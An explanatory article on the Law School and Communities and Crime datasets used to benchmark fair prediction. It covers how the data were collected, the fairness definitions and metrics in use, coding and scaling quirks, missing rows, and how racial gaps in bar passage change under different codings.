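# The Law School and Communities and Crime datasets as tests of fair prediction

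## What are these two datasets, and how do they test fairness?

The Law School dataset and the Communities and Crime dataset are public tables of American records from the 1990s. They are standard tests in algorithmic fairness, a branch of machine learning that studies how predictive models treat different groups of people. Researchers who develop a method for making predictions fairer typically test it on one or both datasets, then report how accurate the predictions remain and how much they still differ between racial groups.

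Each row of the Law School data describes a student who entered an American law school in 1991 and whom the Law School Admission Council followed through the bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers. The usual inputs are the student's score on the law school admission test (LSAT), undergraduate grade average (UGPA), and some demographic columns. The target, the quantity a model has to predict, varies from paper to paper. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) uses the student's first-year law school grade average, standardized within each school. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) lists a yes-or-no target, whether the student passed the bar exam. The protected attribute, the characteristic across which researchers compare predictions, is usually race, often coded as white or non-white.

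Each of the 1,994 rows in the Communities and Crime dataset describes a community in one of 46 states. The columns combine socio-economic figures from the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police departments, and FBI crime figures for 1995. The usual target is the number of violent crimes per 100,000 residents, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because each row describes a community rather than a person, researchers have to derive race, the protected attribute, from population figures. Le Quy and colleagues split the communities at a threshold in the share of Black residents, while Generali Lince and colleagues separate those with a white majority from the rest. With either method, any gap between the groups is a difference between sets of communities, not between individuals.

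*Algorithmic fairness datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) ranks Communities and Crime first and Law School second among the datasets most used for fair regression, which means predicting a number while limiting differences between groups in the predictions or in their errors. Student, a set of Portuguese school grades, ranks third. Communities and Crime also ranks third for rich-subgroup fairness, where a requirement must hold for a very large number of subgroups and not only for a few broad ones. It follows Adult, a table of US census incomes, and COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants in Florida. Fair regression is a small field, though. Across the 558 articles in the survey, Fabris and colleagues counted 26 uses of Communities and Crime and 17 of Law School, against 118 of Adult.

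That count stops in June 2021, but the practice continues. In April 2026, Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri tested a new fair regression method on both datasets in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*. Generali Lince and colleagues did the same with a different method a month later.

### How a benchmark run works

Le Nhat and colleagues, for example, hold out 20% of the rows as a test set. They use 70% of the remainder to train an ordinary model with no fairness requirement, a random forest (an average over many decision trees, here 200). They use the other 30% to estimate how the model's predictions are distributed within each group, which the fairness method needs to adjust them. On Communities and Crime, that leaves roughly 1,120 towns for training, 480 for the adjustment and 400 for the test. On the test rows, they compute the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared difference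 between target and prediction, and a measure of the group gap in the predictions. They repeat the whole procedure 20 times and also report the spread of the results, which is sensible because the test set contains only a few hundred towns.

Neither the error nor the group gap means much alone. A model that predicts the same crime rate for every town has no group gap, but it is useless. Researchers therefore tend to compare curves of error against group gap. Many methods have a setting for how strictly to enforce fairness. Raising it moves the model from unconstrained, with low error and a wide gap, towards full equality, with some loss of accuracy. One method beats another if it has lower error at the same gap. Generali Lince and colleagues plot these curves for several methods and include the error of the constant prediction for reference.

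Some methods may use the protected attribute when making a prediction (the "aware" setting), while others may use it only beforehand (the "unaware" setting). The unaware setting is harder, so results from the two are not directly comparable. Deleting the race column does not remove the information in it, because other columns can stand in for race. Le Quy and colleagues give zip code as an example.

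Fabris and colleagues know of no fairness dataset that is used to track progress over time, as benchmarks are elsewhere in machine learning. They attribute this to the lack of agreement on which measure to report.

### The definitions in use

Write X for the inputs, A for the protected attribute, Y for the target and f(X) for the prediction. *Demographic parity* is the requirement that predictions have the same distribution in every group. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, state it as

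P(f(X) ≥ z | A = a) = P(f(X) ≥ z), for every group a and every value z.

For example, the share of students with predicted grades above any cut-off is the same for Black and white students. Any yes-or-no rule that applies a threshold to the predictions will then select from all groups at equal rates, which equal averages alone would not guarantee.

The *KS distance* (for Kolmogorov and Smirnov) measures how far a model falls short of demographic parity. Let F_a(t) = P(f(X) ≤ t | A = a) be the share of group a with predictions at or below t. Then

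KS = the largest value of |F_a(t) − F_b(t)| over all t and all pairs of groups a and b.

If 30% of one group and 70% of the other have predictions at or below 0.5, and no other cut-off shows a wider difference, the KS distance is 0.4. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) defines demographic parity as a KS distance of zero between every two groups. Agarwal and colleagues instead compare each group with the whole population, so the results are not interchangeable. With two groups, a group's distance from the population equals the KS distance between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the data. If the groups make up 85% and 15% of the data, a KS distance of 0.4 between them corresponds to a distance from the population of 0.06 for the majority and 0.34 for the minority. Generali Lince and colleagues check the difference only on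 a grid of 50 bins, so their figure can fall slightly below the true maximum.

*Separation* brings in the true outcome. It requires that among cases with the same outcome, predictions do not depend on group:

P(f(X) ≤ t | Y = y, A = a) = P(f(X) ≤ t | Y = y, A = b), for all t, all y and every pair of groups a and b.

Among students who passed the bar, for example, the model must predict a pass equally often in each group, and the same must hold among those who failed. For yes-or-no predictions, this requirement is usually called equalized odds. Le Quy and colleagues measure its violation by taking the difference between groups in how often the model predicts a pass, first among those who passed and then among those who failed, and adding the two, which gives a scale from 0 to 2. The requirement is harder to check for a numerical target because the cases spread over many values of the outcome,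 often leaving only a few from each group at any one value. The researcher may therefore have to pool neighbouring values or model them.

A perfect model, one with f(X) = Y in every case, always satisfies separation, but it satisfies demographic parity only if the groups do not differ in their actual outcomes. Le Quy and colleagues say the main disadvantage of demographic parity is that it ignores the true outcome. That objection is fair where the recorded outcome is reliable, but it is weaker for crime, since police records include only the crimes that somebody reported and an officer wrote down.

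*Bounded group loss* concerns errors only, and caps the average error in each group:

E(ℓ(Y, f(X)) | A = a) ≤ ζ, for every group a.

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of error for a single case, and ζ is the cap. A university might require that the average loss of its grade predictions be at most 0.02 for every racial group. In Agarwal and colleagues' grade example, the loss is half the squared error and grades are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a prediction of 0.6 for a student who earned 0.8 has a loss of 0.02. A model could satisfy a rule of equal errors by predicting worse for the group that is easier to predict, but doing so would not help it satisfy bounded group loss. If no model can meet the cap for some group, Agarwal and colleagues take that as a sign that the group needs more data or more informative columns.

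### Confounders, mediators and selection effects

All of these definitions describe a gap without explaining it. The most common way to look for an explanation is to divide the cases into strata, sets that share some other characteristic, and check whether the gap remains within each one. For example, suppose 2,000 pupils sit an exam.

| | Upper stratum | Lower stratum | All pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
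| Group 1 | 720 of 800 pass (90%) | 80 of 200 pass (40%) | 800 of 1,000 pass (80%) |
| Group 2 | 180 of 200 pass (90%) | 320 of 800 pass (40%) | 500 of 1,000 pass (50%) |

There is a gap of 30 percentage points overall, but no gap within any stratum. Group membership may make no difference to anyone's chances, but that does not follow from the lack of a gap within strata.

Suppose group 1 is the pupils who chose to attend an evening class, and the upper stratum is the pupils from well-off homes. Coming from a well-off home makes a pupil more likely to attend and more likely to pass, while the class itself teaches nothing. Household wealth is then a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables that makes them move together even if neither affects the other. If the school sent everyone to the class, the pass rate in group 2 would stay at 50%.

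Suppose instead that a coin toss decided who attended, and that the upper stratum is the pupils who had finished the textbook by the day of the exam. The class raises the share who finish from 20% to 80%, and finishing raises the chance of a pass from 40% to 90%. Finishing the book is a *mediator*, a variable through which one variable affects another. The class causes the entire gap, so if the school sent everyone to it, the pass rate in group 2 would rise from 50% to 80%.

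Every cell of the table is the same in both stories. With the confounder, half of all pupils are well-off, 80% of those attend, and 90% of those pass. With the mediator, half of all pupils attend, 80% of those finish the book, and 90% of those pass. Both give 36% of 2,000, or 720 pupils. More pupils of the same kind or a cleverer analysis of the same three columns would not help us tell the stories apart. We need knowledge from outside the table, in this case about the coin and the order of events.

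The fairness measures are also the same whether the class is worthless or decisive, since they depend only on the cells. For example, a model that ignores group and predicts the pass rate of each pupil's stratum, 0.9 or 0.4, gives the lower prediction to 20% of group 1 and 80% of group 2. The KS distance is therefore 0.6. Among pupils who passed, 90% of group 1 but only 36% of group 2 had the higher prediction, which violates separation. The mean squared error is 0.12 in group 1 and 0.21 in group 2, so the model would also fail a cap of 0.2 on mean squared error in each group.

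A confounder of race and law school grades would have to be a cause of both, and neither an LSAT score nor poverty causes a student's race. If a gap in grades between racial groups shrinks when we compare students with similar scores, the more likely explanations are mediation and a shared historical cause. In mediation, the treatment of a racial group affects its members' schooling, which affects their scores and later their grades. Slavery and legal segregation are examples of a shared historical cause, because they shaped both the racial categories themselves and what the families in each could own and pass on. Fairness papers often use "confounding" loosely to describe any case where a third variable accounts for a gap.

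Le Nhat and colleagues simulate data in which one input, x₁, causes both group membership and the outcome. The protected attribute A is 1 if x₁ is zero or more and 0 if it is negative, and the target is 3(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + A) plus noise. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, so the average target differs between the two groups by about 7.8, of which 3 comes from A itself and 4.8 from x₁. No column in the Law School data determines a student's race the way x₁ determines A.

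Communities and Crime is less clear-cut because its protected attribute is a town's racial make-up. Poverty cannot change a resident's race, but it can change who lives in a town by affecting rents and house prices. Poverty might therefore be a confounder, a mediator, or partly both, and data from a single census year give little evidence of whether the poverty or the racial make-up came first.

The way cases were selected for a dataset can also create or hide a gap. A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises because the data include only cases that passed some filter. If a school has 400 applicants, 100 for each combination of high or low test scores and high or low grades, then scores and grades are unrelated. Suppose the school rejects only those who are low on both. Among the 300 it admits, all the low scorers have high grades, but only half of the high scorers do, so scores and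 grades are now negatively related. Fabris and colleagues point to a real case in German Credit, another popular fairness dataset, which includes only people a bank had already decided to lend to. The Law School data have a similar filter, since they include only people who had already been admitted to a law school.

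## What does a row in each dataset record, and who is missing?

Each row in the Law School data began with a questionnaire that a first-year law student completed in autumn 1991. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) collected the data to settle an argument about affirmative action. Wightman and Ramsey (1998), in *LSAC National Longitudinal Bar Passage Study*, trace the study to rumours that very few examinees of colour passed the bar, which had made some potential applicants doubt whether law school was worth the time and money. Linda Wightman ran the study, and Henry Ramsey, a retired judge and former law school dean, wrote the report's historical introduction.

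According to Ramsey, most historically white law schools set up special admission programmes for minority students in the two or three years after Martin Luther King's assassination in 1968. Twenty years later, critics claimed that the great majority of these students flunked out or graduated and then failed the bar. A 1988 newspaper article repeated the common assumption that about 30% of minority candidates passed at the first attempt. Nobody could check these figures nationally, because most boards of bar examiners and state supreme courts refused to release results. LSAC agreed to pay for a national study in 1989, and Wightman found that 85% of examinees of colour passed within the study period.

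Wightman wanted to know whether the bar exam kept people out of the profession, so the study counts graduates as having passed if they took the exam in two states at once and passed in only one. A first-time result is the earliest result that Wightman could match to the student. The follow-up ended when a student passed, or after five rounds of the exam, about two years after graduation.

### From 40,000 entrants to 23,103 bar results

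LSAC invited all 172 mainland US law schools approved by the American Bar Association, and 163 took part. Wightman reports how many students remained at each stage.

| Stage | Students |
|---|---|
| Entered law school in autumn 1991 | about 40,000 |
| Returned the questionnaire | 29,234 |
| Agreed to the release of their grades and bar results | 27,478 |
| Had graduated when the study ended | 24,814 |
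| Had a bar result on record | 23,103 |

The Law School dataset lost the most students at the start. About 12,500 entrants, almost a third of the class, are missing because their school declined to take part, or because they ignored the questionnaire or withheld consent. Wightman cites her own earlier analysis, in which she found the participants representative of the whole class.

Of the students who agreed to take part, 2,431 left law school without a degree. The schools did not report which of them had failed their courses and which had left for other reasons. Another 113 were still studying in autumn 1996, 108 had dropped out of the study, mostly by transferring to a school outside it, and Wightman lost track of 12. A file that contains only people with bar results omits the students who left law school. This matters for the original dispute because the critics were talking about failure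 in law school as well as failure at the bar.

The last group missing from the data is the 1,711 graduates for whom Wightman found no bar result. Some may never have taken the exam. Others may have failed it in one of the 14 states that declined to supply data. For those states, she had to rely on the law schools and on published lists of people who passed, so a graduate who failed could easily have no recorded result. Wightman matched 967 students through the published lists alone, and calculated from their graduation dates that at most 64 of them could have failed earlier without it being recorded. That is reassuring about the first-time pass records, but the check leaves out graduates who never passed.

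The unmatched graduates differ slightly from the rest. Wightman found no result for 134 of 1,502 Black graduates (8.9%) and 1,386 of 20,671 white graduates (6.7%). The unmatched graduates' first-year grades were 0.27 standard deviations lower than those of the other graduates. Wightman considers none of these differences practically significant, but her report gives the minimum for a significant difference in grades as 2 standard deviations. This looks like a misprint for 0.2, the usual value for a small effect. The recorded pass rates are therefore probably slightly too high, though there are too few unmatched graduates to change them much.

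People often call these data "admissions" data, which is misleading because they include no rejected applicants. Le Quy and colleagues describe them as law school admission records, and the copy in the R package fairml (*Law School Admission Council data*) is named "law.school.admissions". *FairReweighing* (2025) presents the prediction of first-year grades as something a school might use to decide whom to admit. A school would have to apply such a model to all its applicants, including the kind it has so far turned away, for whom the data contain no grades.

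### How the grades and schools are coded

Law schools grade on different scales, so Wightman standardized grades within each school. If g is a student's grade average, m the mean at the student's school and s the standard deviation there, the standardized grade is

z = (g − m) / s.

The first-year average, a common target in fairness papers, is a z-score computed within each school, so it measures how a student did relative to classmates. If one school has a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and another has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a student with a 3.4 at the first and a student with a 2.8 at the second both get a z of 1. A student with a z of 0 at a highly selective school might well have been near the top of the class elsewhere.

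Wightman needed to compare students across schools, so she adjusted their cumulative grades for the strength of the school. She first fitted a single linear regression to all students, with standardized grades as the outcome and LSAT and UGPA as the inputs. She used it to predict a grade for every student, then averaged these predictions within each school. Finally, she added the school's average prediction to the standardized grade of each of its students:

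adjusted grade = z + (mean predicted z at the student's school).

At a school with a mean prediction of 0.1, everyone gains 0.1. At a school with a mean prediction of −0.2, everyone loses 0.2.

The adjustment is probably too small. Standardizing removes every difference between schools from the grades but not from the LSAT scores, so the regression underestimates the relationship between scores and grades within a typical school. With one input and the same relationship in every school, the estimated slope is the within-school slope multiplied by the share of the input's variance that lies within schools. If half of the variance in LSAT scores were between schools, the slope and the adjustment would both be half as large as they should be.

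Wightman also used cluster analysis, a statistical way of grouping similar cases, to sort the schools into six clusters by enrolment, tuition, selectivity, student-faculty ratio, share of minority students, median LSAT and median UGPA. The table shows averages across the schools in each cluster, with LSAT scores on the 10-to-48 scale then in use.

| Cluster | Median LSAT | Median UGPA | Tuition | Minority students | Graduates in the study |
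|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.1 | 3.50 | $13,659 | 20% | 2,229 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 3.34 | $11,153 | 19% | 4,651 |
| 3 | 37.7 | 3.29 | $3,481 | 15% | 6,703 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 3.09 | $11,428 | 12% | 8,451 |
| 5 | 32.3 | 3.05 | $6,141 | 8% | 1,999 |
| 6 | 29.3 | 2.86 | $3,136 | 58% | 657 |

The report also lists 52 schools in cluster 1 and 19 in cluster 4, but these numbers must be swapped. Otherwise, each school in cluster 4 would have supplied about 445 graduates to the study from a single class, even though average enrolment at those schools was 797 across all class years.

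The fairml documentation describes the clusters as tiers of law school prestige. Their numbering follows test scores and undergraduate grades, but tuition and racial make-up also helped determine each school's cluster. In cluster 6, 58% of students belonged to a minority, against at most 20% in any other cluster, so the cluster column can partly stand in for race.

### The file that machine learning papers use

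The data reached computer scientists largely through Richard Sander, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who wrote a much-debated article on affirmative action in 2004 and put the data on his university web page. Berk and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, used that copy, which has 27,478 rows and 36 columns. They describe the rows as students who went on to take the bar exam, but 27,478 is the number of students who agreed to take part, and 4,375 of them have no bar result. An earlier legal study, Clydesdale's *A Forked River Runs Through Law School* (2004), also counts 27,478 students. *Fair Classification via Transformer Neural Networks* (2022) names a different host for the data, Project SEAPHE, a research project on admissions preferences.

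Most papers use a shorter table. Le Quy and colleagues list its 12 columns: LSAT, UGPA, first-year and cumulative law school grades, two columns for class rank by decile, family income in five brackets, full-time or part-time status, sex, race, school tier and bar passage. This table keeps the standardized grades and the six-way grouping of schools but omits Wightman's adjusted grades.

First-year grades are harder to predict when a model can't adjust for the school a student attends. *FairReweighing* includes the school cluster among the inputs, so its models can allow for the strength of a student's classmates. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) follows an earlier study by Kusner and colleagues and uses only race, LSAT and UGPA. With those inputs, a student with an LSAT score of 42 who earns average grades at a cluster 1 school looks like someone who did worse than expected,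 while a student with the same score at a cluster 5 school probably comes near the top of the class. If the two students also share the same race and UGPA, the model has to predict the same grade for both.

Some columns have also changed their meaning, or at least their description, as the file passed from hand to hand:

- Le Quy and colleagues explain the full-time column as whether the student will work full-time or part-time. *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022) explains it as full-time or part-time study, which is more plausible, since many law schools run part-time programmes.
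- Le Quy and colleagues and fairml describe the bar column as passage on the first try. *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD* (2025) describes it as eventual passage, and *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) as passage on the first or second attempt. The pass rate in Le Quy and colleagues' file is 89%, below the 95% who eventually passed in Wightman's report, which fits their description of that file. It does not settle what the column means in other copies.
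- The file in *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD* has a column with a neural network's prediction of whether the student would pass the bar. This is the output of another model and not a fact about the student. If that network learned from race, the column can bring race back into a model that is not supposed to use it.

The choice of target can also be odd. *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD* predicts undergraduate grades from inputs that include bar passage, and fairml's documentation describes a similar set-up from a 2018 paper by Komiyama and colleagues. Both use a later event to predict an earlier one, because students earned their undergraduate grades years before they took the bar. Such a task can still test whether an algorithm works as intended, but nobody would need to make this prediction in practice.

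### Why the row counts differ

Few papers agree on how many students the Law School dataset contains. *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?* (2025) uses a version that Kusner and colleagues processed, which has 21,792 students. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) uses 20,649 and follows the set-up of Agarwal and colleagues, including a second test on a random sample of 2,000.

| Rows | Where | What is known about the rows |
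|---|---|---|
| 27,478 | Berk and colleagues | Equals the number who agreed to take part |
| 22,407 | *FairReweighing*; *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD* | Filter unclear |
| 22,368 | *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* | The 22,407 minus 39 incomplete rows |
| 22,342 | Le Nhat and colleagues | Filter unclear |
| 21,792 | *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?* | Six columns, from Kusner and colleagues |
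| 20,800 | fairml | Processed largely as in Komiyama and colleagues |
| 20,798 | Le Quy and colleagues; *Fair Classification via Transformer Neural Networks* | No missing values in 12 columns |
| 20,649 | *Fair and Accurate Regression* | Filter unclear |
| 19,567 | *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* | Black and white students only |

Missing values probably account for much of the variation. Of the 23,103 graduates with a bar result, Wightman had an LSAT score for 22,996, undergraduate grades for 22,918 and a first-year average for 22,385. The last figure is close to several of the counts in the table. A researcher who also requires complete figures for family income, class rank and cumulative grades will lose more students, which may be how the smaller files arose. These losses are not random, since some schools gave no first-year grades, and requiring those grades would remove all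 of their students.

Race is another likely reason. The 20,649 rows may include only Black and white examinees. Wightman counted 20,653 of them, although dropping incomplete rows could produce a similar number by chance. *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* lists 88.2% of students as white, 6% as Black, 4% as Asian and 1.8% as other, with no Hispanic category. That version seems to count Hispanic students as white, because 83.5% of Wightman's examinees were white, and adding her Mexican American, Puerto Rican and other Hispanic examinees brings the share to 88.1%.

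Something similar may have happened in the file of Le Nhat and colleagues, which has 20,641 white and 1,701 non-white students. Le Quy and colleagues count 3,307 non-white students in a smaller file. So two papers that compare white with non-white students in "the Law School dataset" can be comparing quite different groups.

A few papers use the name Law School for different data. *fairret* (2023) uses 65,535 law school applications and predicts whether each was accepted or rejected. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) appears to use the same source, which it describes as more than 100,000 applications to 25 law schools between 2005 and 2007, but credits it to Wightman. A sheet in old versions of Excel holds 65,536 rows, exactly enough for a header and 65,535 records, so the *fairret* copy has probably lost its remaining rows. *Few-Shot Fairness* (2024) uses 19,789 applications that applicants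 reported on a website between 2013 and 2019. These files include rejected applicants but have no law school grades or bar results.

### How the Communities and Crime table came about

Michael Redmond and Alok Baveja published the paper behind the Communities and Crime data in 2002. According to Fabris and colleagues, Redmond and Baveja were building a software tool to help American police departments find communities similar to their own and learn from each other. To judge similarity, the tool needed a broad description of each community.

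Redmond later donated the table to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of datasets. In the notes to *Communities and Crime* (2009), he explains that he kept any column with a plausible connection to crime so that researchers could test algorithms that choose or weight their inputs. The table has 122 such columns, plus the target and five that identify the community or assign it to a test fold.

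The police columns come from the Law Enforcement Management and Administrative Statistics (LEMAS) survey. The crime figures are five years newer than the survey and the census, so a model predicts crime from older data about a community. Redmond left out any community missing from either the census or the crime data.

Two years later he released the same data in its original units as the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime Unnormalized* (2011), which makes the rows easier to interpret. The smallest community has 10,005 residents, so villages and most of rural America are missing. The median community has 22,792, and the largest, New York City, has 7.3 million. Each community is one row, so a method that minimizes the average error over rows gives New York no more weight than a town of 10,005.

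The target is the total number of murders, rapes, robberies and assaults divided by the population. The average community had about 378 assaults, 163 robberies, 36 rapes and 6 murders per 100,000 residents. A model of "violent crime" is therefore mostly a model of recorded assaults. Redmond also relays an FBI warning that such figures are too simple a basis for judging communities. Visitors, for instance, raise a town's rate because they can be victims or offenders but do not count as residents.

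### What the scaling hides

In the 2009 release, which most fairness papers use, every numeric column runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Redmond set values more than three standard deviations above the column's mean to 1, and those more than three below it to 0. He warns that comparisons between columns make no sense after this scaling. For example, Hispanic income per head has a higher scaled mean (0.39) than white income per head (0.37), although the mean in dollars is lower for Hispanic income ($11,019) than for white income ($16,568).

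The unnormalized release lets us translate the scaled values back, at least roughly. The violent crime rate has a mean of 589 per 100,000 and a standard deviation of 615, so a scaled value of 1 stands for anything above

589 + 3 × 615 = 2,434 crimes per 100,000 residents.

An error of 0.1 on the scaled target thus means about 240 crimes per 100,000. The highest rate in the data is 4,877, twice the cut-off. A model trained on the scaled target can't learn that this town is more violent than one at 2,500, because both rates are above the cut-off. Le Quy and colleagues call a community "high-crime" if its scaled value is above 0.7, or about 1,700 crimes per 100,000. They find 122 such communities, and the unnormalized release has 118 above 1,700, so this conversion seems about right.

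The same calculation matters more for race. The share of Black residents has a mean of 9.3% and a standard deviation of 14.2 percentage points, which puts the cut-off at about 52%. Every community above that level has the same value, 1. Le Quy and colleagues describe the scaled column as a percentage of the population and divide the communities at 0.06. This corresponds to about 3%, not 6%, because the median is 0.06 in the scaled column and 2.87% in the original. A researcher who split the scaled column at 0.5 to find communities with at least half Black residents would actually split it at about 26%.

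For the share of white residents, the scaling cuts off the low end instead. The mean is 84% and the standard deviation is 16.4 points, so a scaled value of 0 means about 35% or less, and 0.5 means about 67%.

### Missing police figures and missing towns

LEMAS covered police departments with at least 100 officers and a random sample of smaller ones. Most communities in the table are small, so 1,675 of the 1,994 have no police figures. Towns with large departments are heavily over-represented among the other 319. The missing figures span 22 columns, including the number of officers, the police budget and the racial make-up of the force.

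Researchers could delete either the rows or the columns with missing values, but deleting rows would leave very little data. In a copy of the unnormalized release on OpenML, another public collection (Redmond, 2011, *communities-and-crime*), 2,104 of the 2,215 rows lack at least one value, so only 111 would remain. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* keeps all 1,994 rows and reduces the table from 128 columns to 98, about as many as would remain after deleting the police columns and the identifying ones. The police survey then contributes almost nothing to the predictions.

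The column for the share of police officers in drug units is probably incomplete, even though it has no missing values in the unnormalized release. The other police figures in that release are missing for 1,872 communities, and this column's median and most common value are both 0. Most of the zeros probably stand for "not surveyed", but a model will treat those communities as having no officers in drug units.

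Redmond also left out places whose rape counts were missing because of a dispute in some states over how to count rapes. Without those counts, he could not compute a violent crime rate. The unnormalized release keeps these places and leaves the rate blank.

| | 2009 release | Unnormalized release |
|---|---|---|
| Communities | 1,994 | 2,215 |
| Inputs | 122 | 125 |
| Possible targets | 1 | 18 |
| Units | 0 to 1, with extremes cut off | Original |
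| Communities without police figures | 1,675 | 1,872 |
| Communities without a violent crime rate | 0 | 221 |

Of the 221 communities without a violent crime rate, 208 lack a rape count, and the other 13 probably lack an assault count. Removing all 221 from the 2,215 communities in the unnormalized release leaves 1,994, the number of rows in the smaller table. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, many of the omitted communities are in Minnesota, Illinois and Michigan, which have 66, 40 and 108 communities in the unnormalized release. That release covers the District of Columbia and 47 states, leaving out Hawaii, Montana and Nebraska. The smaller table has only 46 state codes, so it omits two of those 48 jurisdictions entirely. A model trained on the 1,994 rows gets little data from the upper Midwest, and its test error doesn't measure how well it would do there, because the same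 towns are missing from the test set.

Researchers could include those towns by predicting a different crime. All 2,215 communities have a murder count, and all but one have a robbery count. Researchers would first need to remove the other crime columns from the inputs, as Redmond advises. The assault rate is the largest part of the violent crime rate and has a correlation of 0.95 with it, so a model given the assault rate would predict violent crime very well without learning anything about the towns.

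## How large are the group gaps, and how much do coding choices change them?

The gap in bar passage between Black and white law graduates looks moderate if we compare pass rates and very large if we compare failure rates. Wightman and Ramsey give results for 23,086 examinees whose race was recorded. "Hispanic" here means Hispanic students who were neither Mexican American nor Puerto Rican.

| Group | Examinees | Passed at first attempt | Passed eventually |
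|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19,285 | 91.9% | 96.7% |
| Asian American | 961 | 80.7% | 91.9% |
| Other | 319 | 83.1% | 91.5% |
| Hispanic | 520 | 74.8% | 89.0% |
| Mexican American | 398 | 75.9% | 88.4% |
| American Indian | 107 | 66.4% | 82.2% |
| Puerto Rican | 128 | 69.5% | 79.7% |
| Black | 1,368 | 61.4% | 77.6% |
| All | 23,086 | 88.6% | 94.8% |

Black examinees eventually passed at 0.80 times the white rate and failed at 6.7 times the white rate (22.4% against 3.3%). Both ratios come from the same four counts. When nearly everyone passes, the ratio of pass rates stays fairly close to 1, but the ratio of failure rates can become large because its denominator is very small. The gap is 19.0 percentage points whether we count passes or failures.

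At the first attempt, the gap in pass rates was 30.5 percentage points, and Black examinees failed at 4.8 times the white rate. Further attempts therefore narrowed the gap in points but increased the ratio of failure rates. Among those who failed at first, 59% of the 1,557 white examinees passed later, compared with 42% of the 528 Black examinees. Black examinees were slightly more likely to give up after one failure (28% against 24%), but most of the difference arose among those who tried again, where 77% of white examinees and 58% of Black examinees eventually passed.

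A simple model shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose each examinee has an underlying score, the scores follow a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, and everyone above a certain mark passes. The gap between the group averages, in standard deviations, is then

d = Φ⁻¹(white pass rate) − Φ⁻¹(Black pass rate),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the normal curve into a number of standard deviations. For first attempts, this gives 1.40 − 0.29 = 1.11. For eventual passage, it gives 1.84 − 0.76 = 1.08. The underlying gap is almost the same, and the extra attempts work like a lower pass mark. Lowering the mark brings the two pass rates closer together because both approach 100%. It also raises the ratio of failure rates, because the share of the higher-scoring group below the mark shrinks faster. Real bar scores need not follow this model, but it gives us a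 way to compare gaps measured at different cut-offs.

Women and men passed the bar at almost the same rate, 87.5% and 89.4% at the first attempt and 94.3% and 95.2% eventually. Wightman measures the strength of these relationships with w, the square root of the ratio of the chi-square statistic to the number of cases. For first-time passage, w is 0.03 for sex and 0.27 for race, where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 is medium. Part of the small difference between the sexes reflects race, since women made up 62% of Black examinees but 42% of white ones. Among white examinees, the pass rate was 0.7 percentage points higher for men, while among Black examinees it was 2.8 points higher for women. Several papers that Le Quy and colleagues survey use sex as the protected attribute in the Law School data. When the target is bar passage, these papers start with hardly any gap in outcomes.

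### Test scores and grades

The LSAT gap is larger than the gap in grades. The table uses Wightman's group averages. The non-white column is the weighted mean of the averages for the non-white groups, excluding students listed as "other", for whom Wightman gives no averages.

| Measure | Black | All non-white | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT (10 to 48) | 29.4 | 32.5 | 37.5 |
| Undergraduate grade average | 2.90 | 3.04 | 3.26 |
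| Three-year law school grades, standardized within school | −0.99 | −0.70 | 0.15 |

The standard deviation of LSAT scores was 5.5, so the gap between Black and white students is

(37.50 − 29.39) / 5.5 = 1.47 standard deviations.

Comparing Black students with all other students, whose mean is 37.2, gives a gap of 1.42. Dividing by the spread within each group instead of the overall spread, which is wider, raises the Black-white gap to about 1.6.

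The gap between Black and white students in law school grades is 1.14 standard deviations, close to the 1.1 that the pass-mark model gives for the bar exam. These grades cover all three years, whereas most fair regression papers predict first-year grades.

### Recoding race

Many fairness papers need a protected attribute with two values, so they merge Wightman's eight groups into two. The table shows the bar results under three codings. Its last column is the gap in underlying scores under the pass-mark model.

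| Comparison | Pass rates | Difference in points | Ratio of pass rates | Ratio of failure rates | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white, first attempt | 61.4%, 91.9% | 30.5 | 0.67 | 4.8 | 1.11 |
| Black and white, eventual | 77.6%, 96.7% | 19.0 | 0.80 | 6.7 | 1.08 |
| Black and all others, first attempt | 61.4%, 90.3% | 28.9 | 0.68 | 4.0 | 1.01 |
| Black and all others, eventual | 77.6%, 95.9% | 18.3 | 0.81 | 5.4 | 0.98 |
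| Non-white and white, first attempt | 71.9%, 91.9% | 20.1 | 0.78 | 3.5 | 0.82 |
| Non-white and white, eventual | 85.3%, 96.7% | 11.4 | 0.88 | 4.4 | 0.79 |

The difference ranges from 11.4 to 30.5 points for the same people taking the same exams. Choosing first-time or eventual passage changes it by 9 to 11 points, and choosing Black or non-white as the minority group changes it by 8 to 10 points. In the last column, however, the gap is about the same for first-time and eventual passage, but smaller when the minority groups are merged.

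Merging has this effect because the non-white groups differ widely. Black examinees are 36% of the non-white group but 55% of its eventual failures. Asian American examinees are 25% of the group but 14% of the failures. Even if a paper reports equal predictions for white and non-white students, its model's predictions could still differ greatly between Black and Asian American students.

Some copies of the Law School data seem to count Hispanic students as white. Moving all three Hispanic groups in the table above from non-white to white leaves the difference in first-time pass rates almost unchanged, at 20.2 points, because their pass rate was fairly close to the non-white average.

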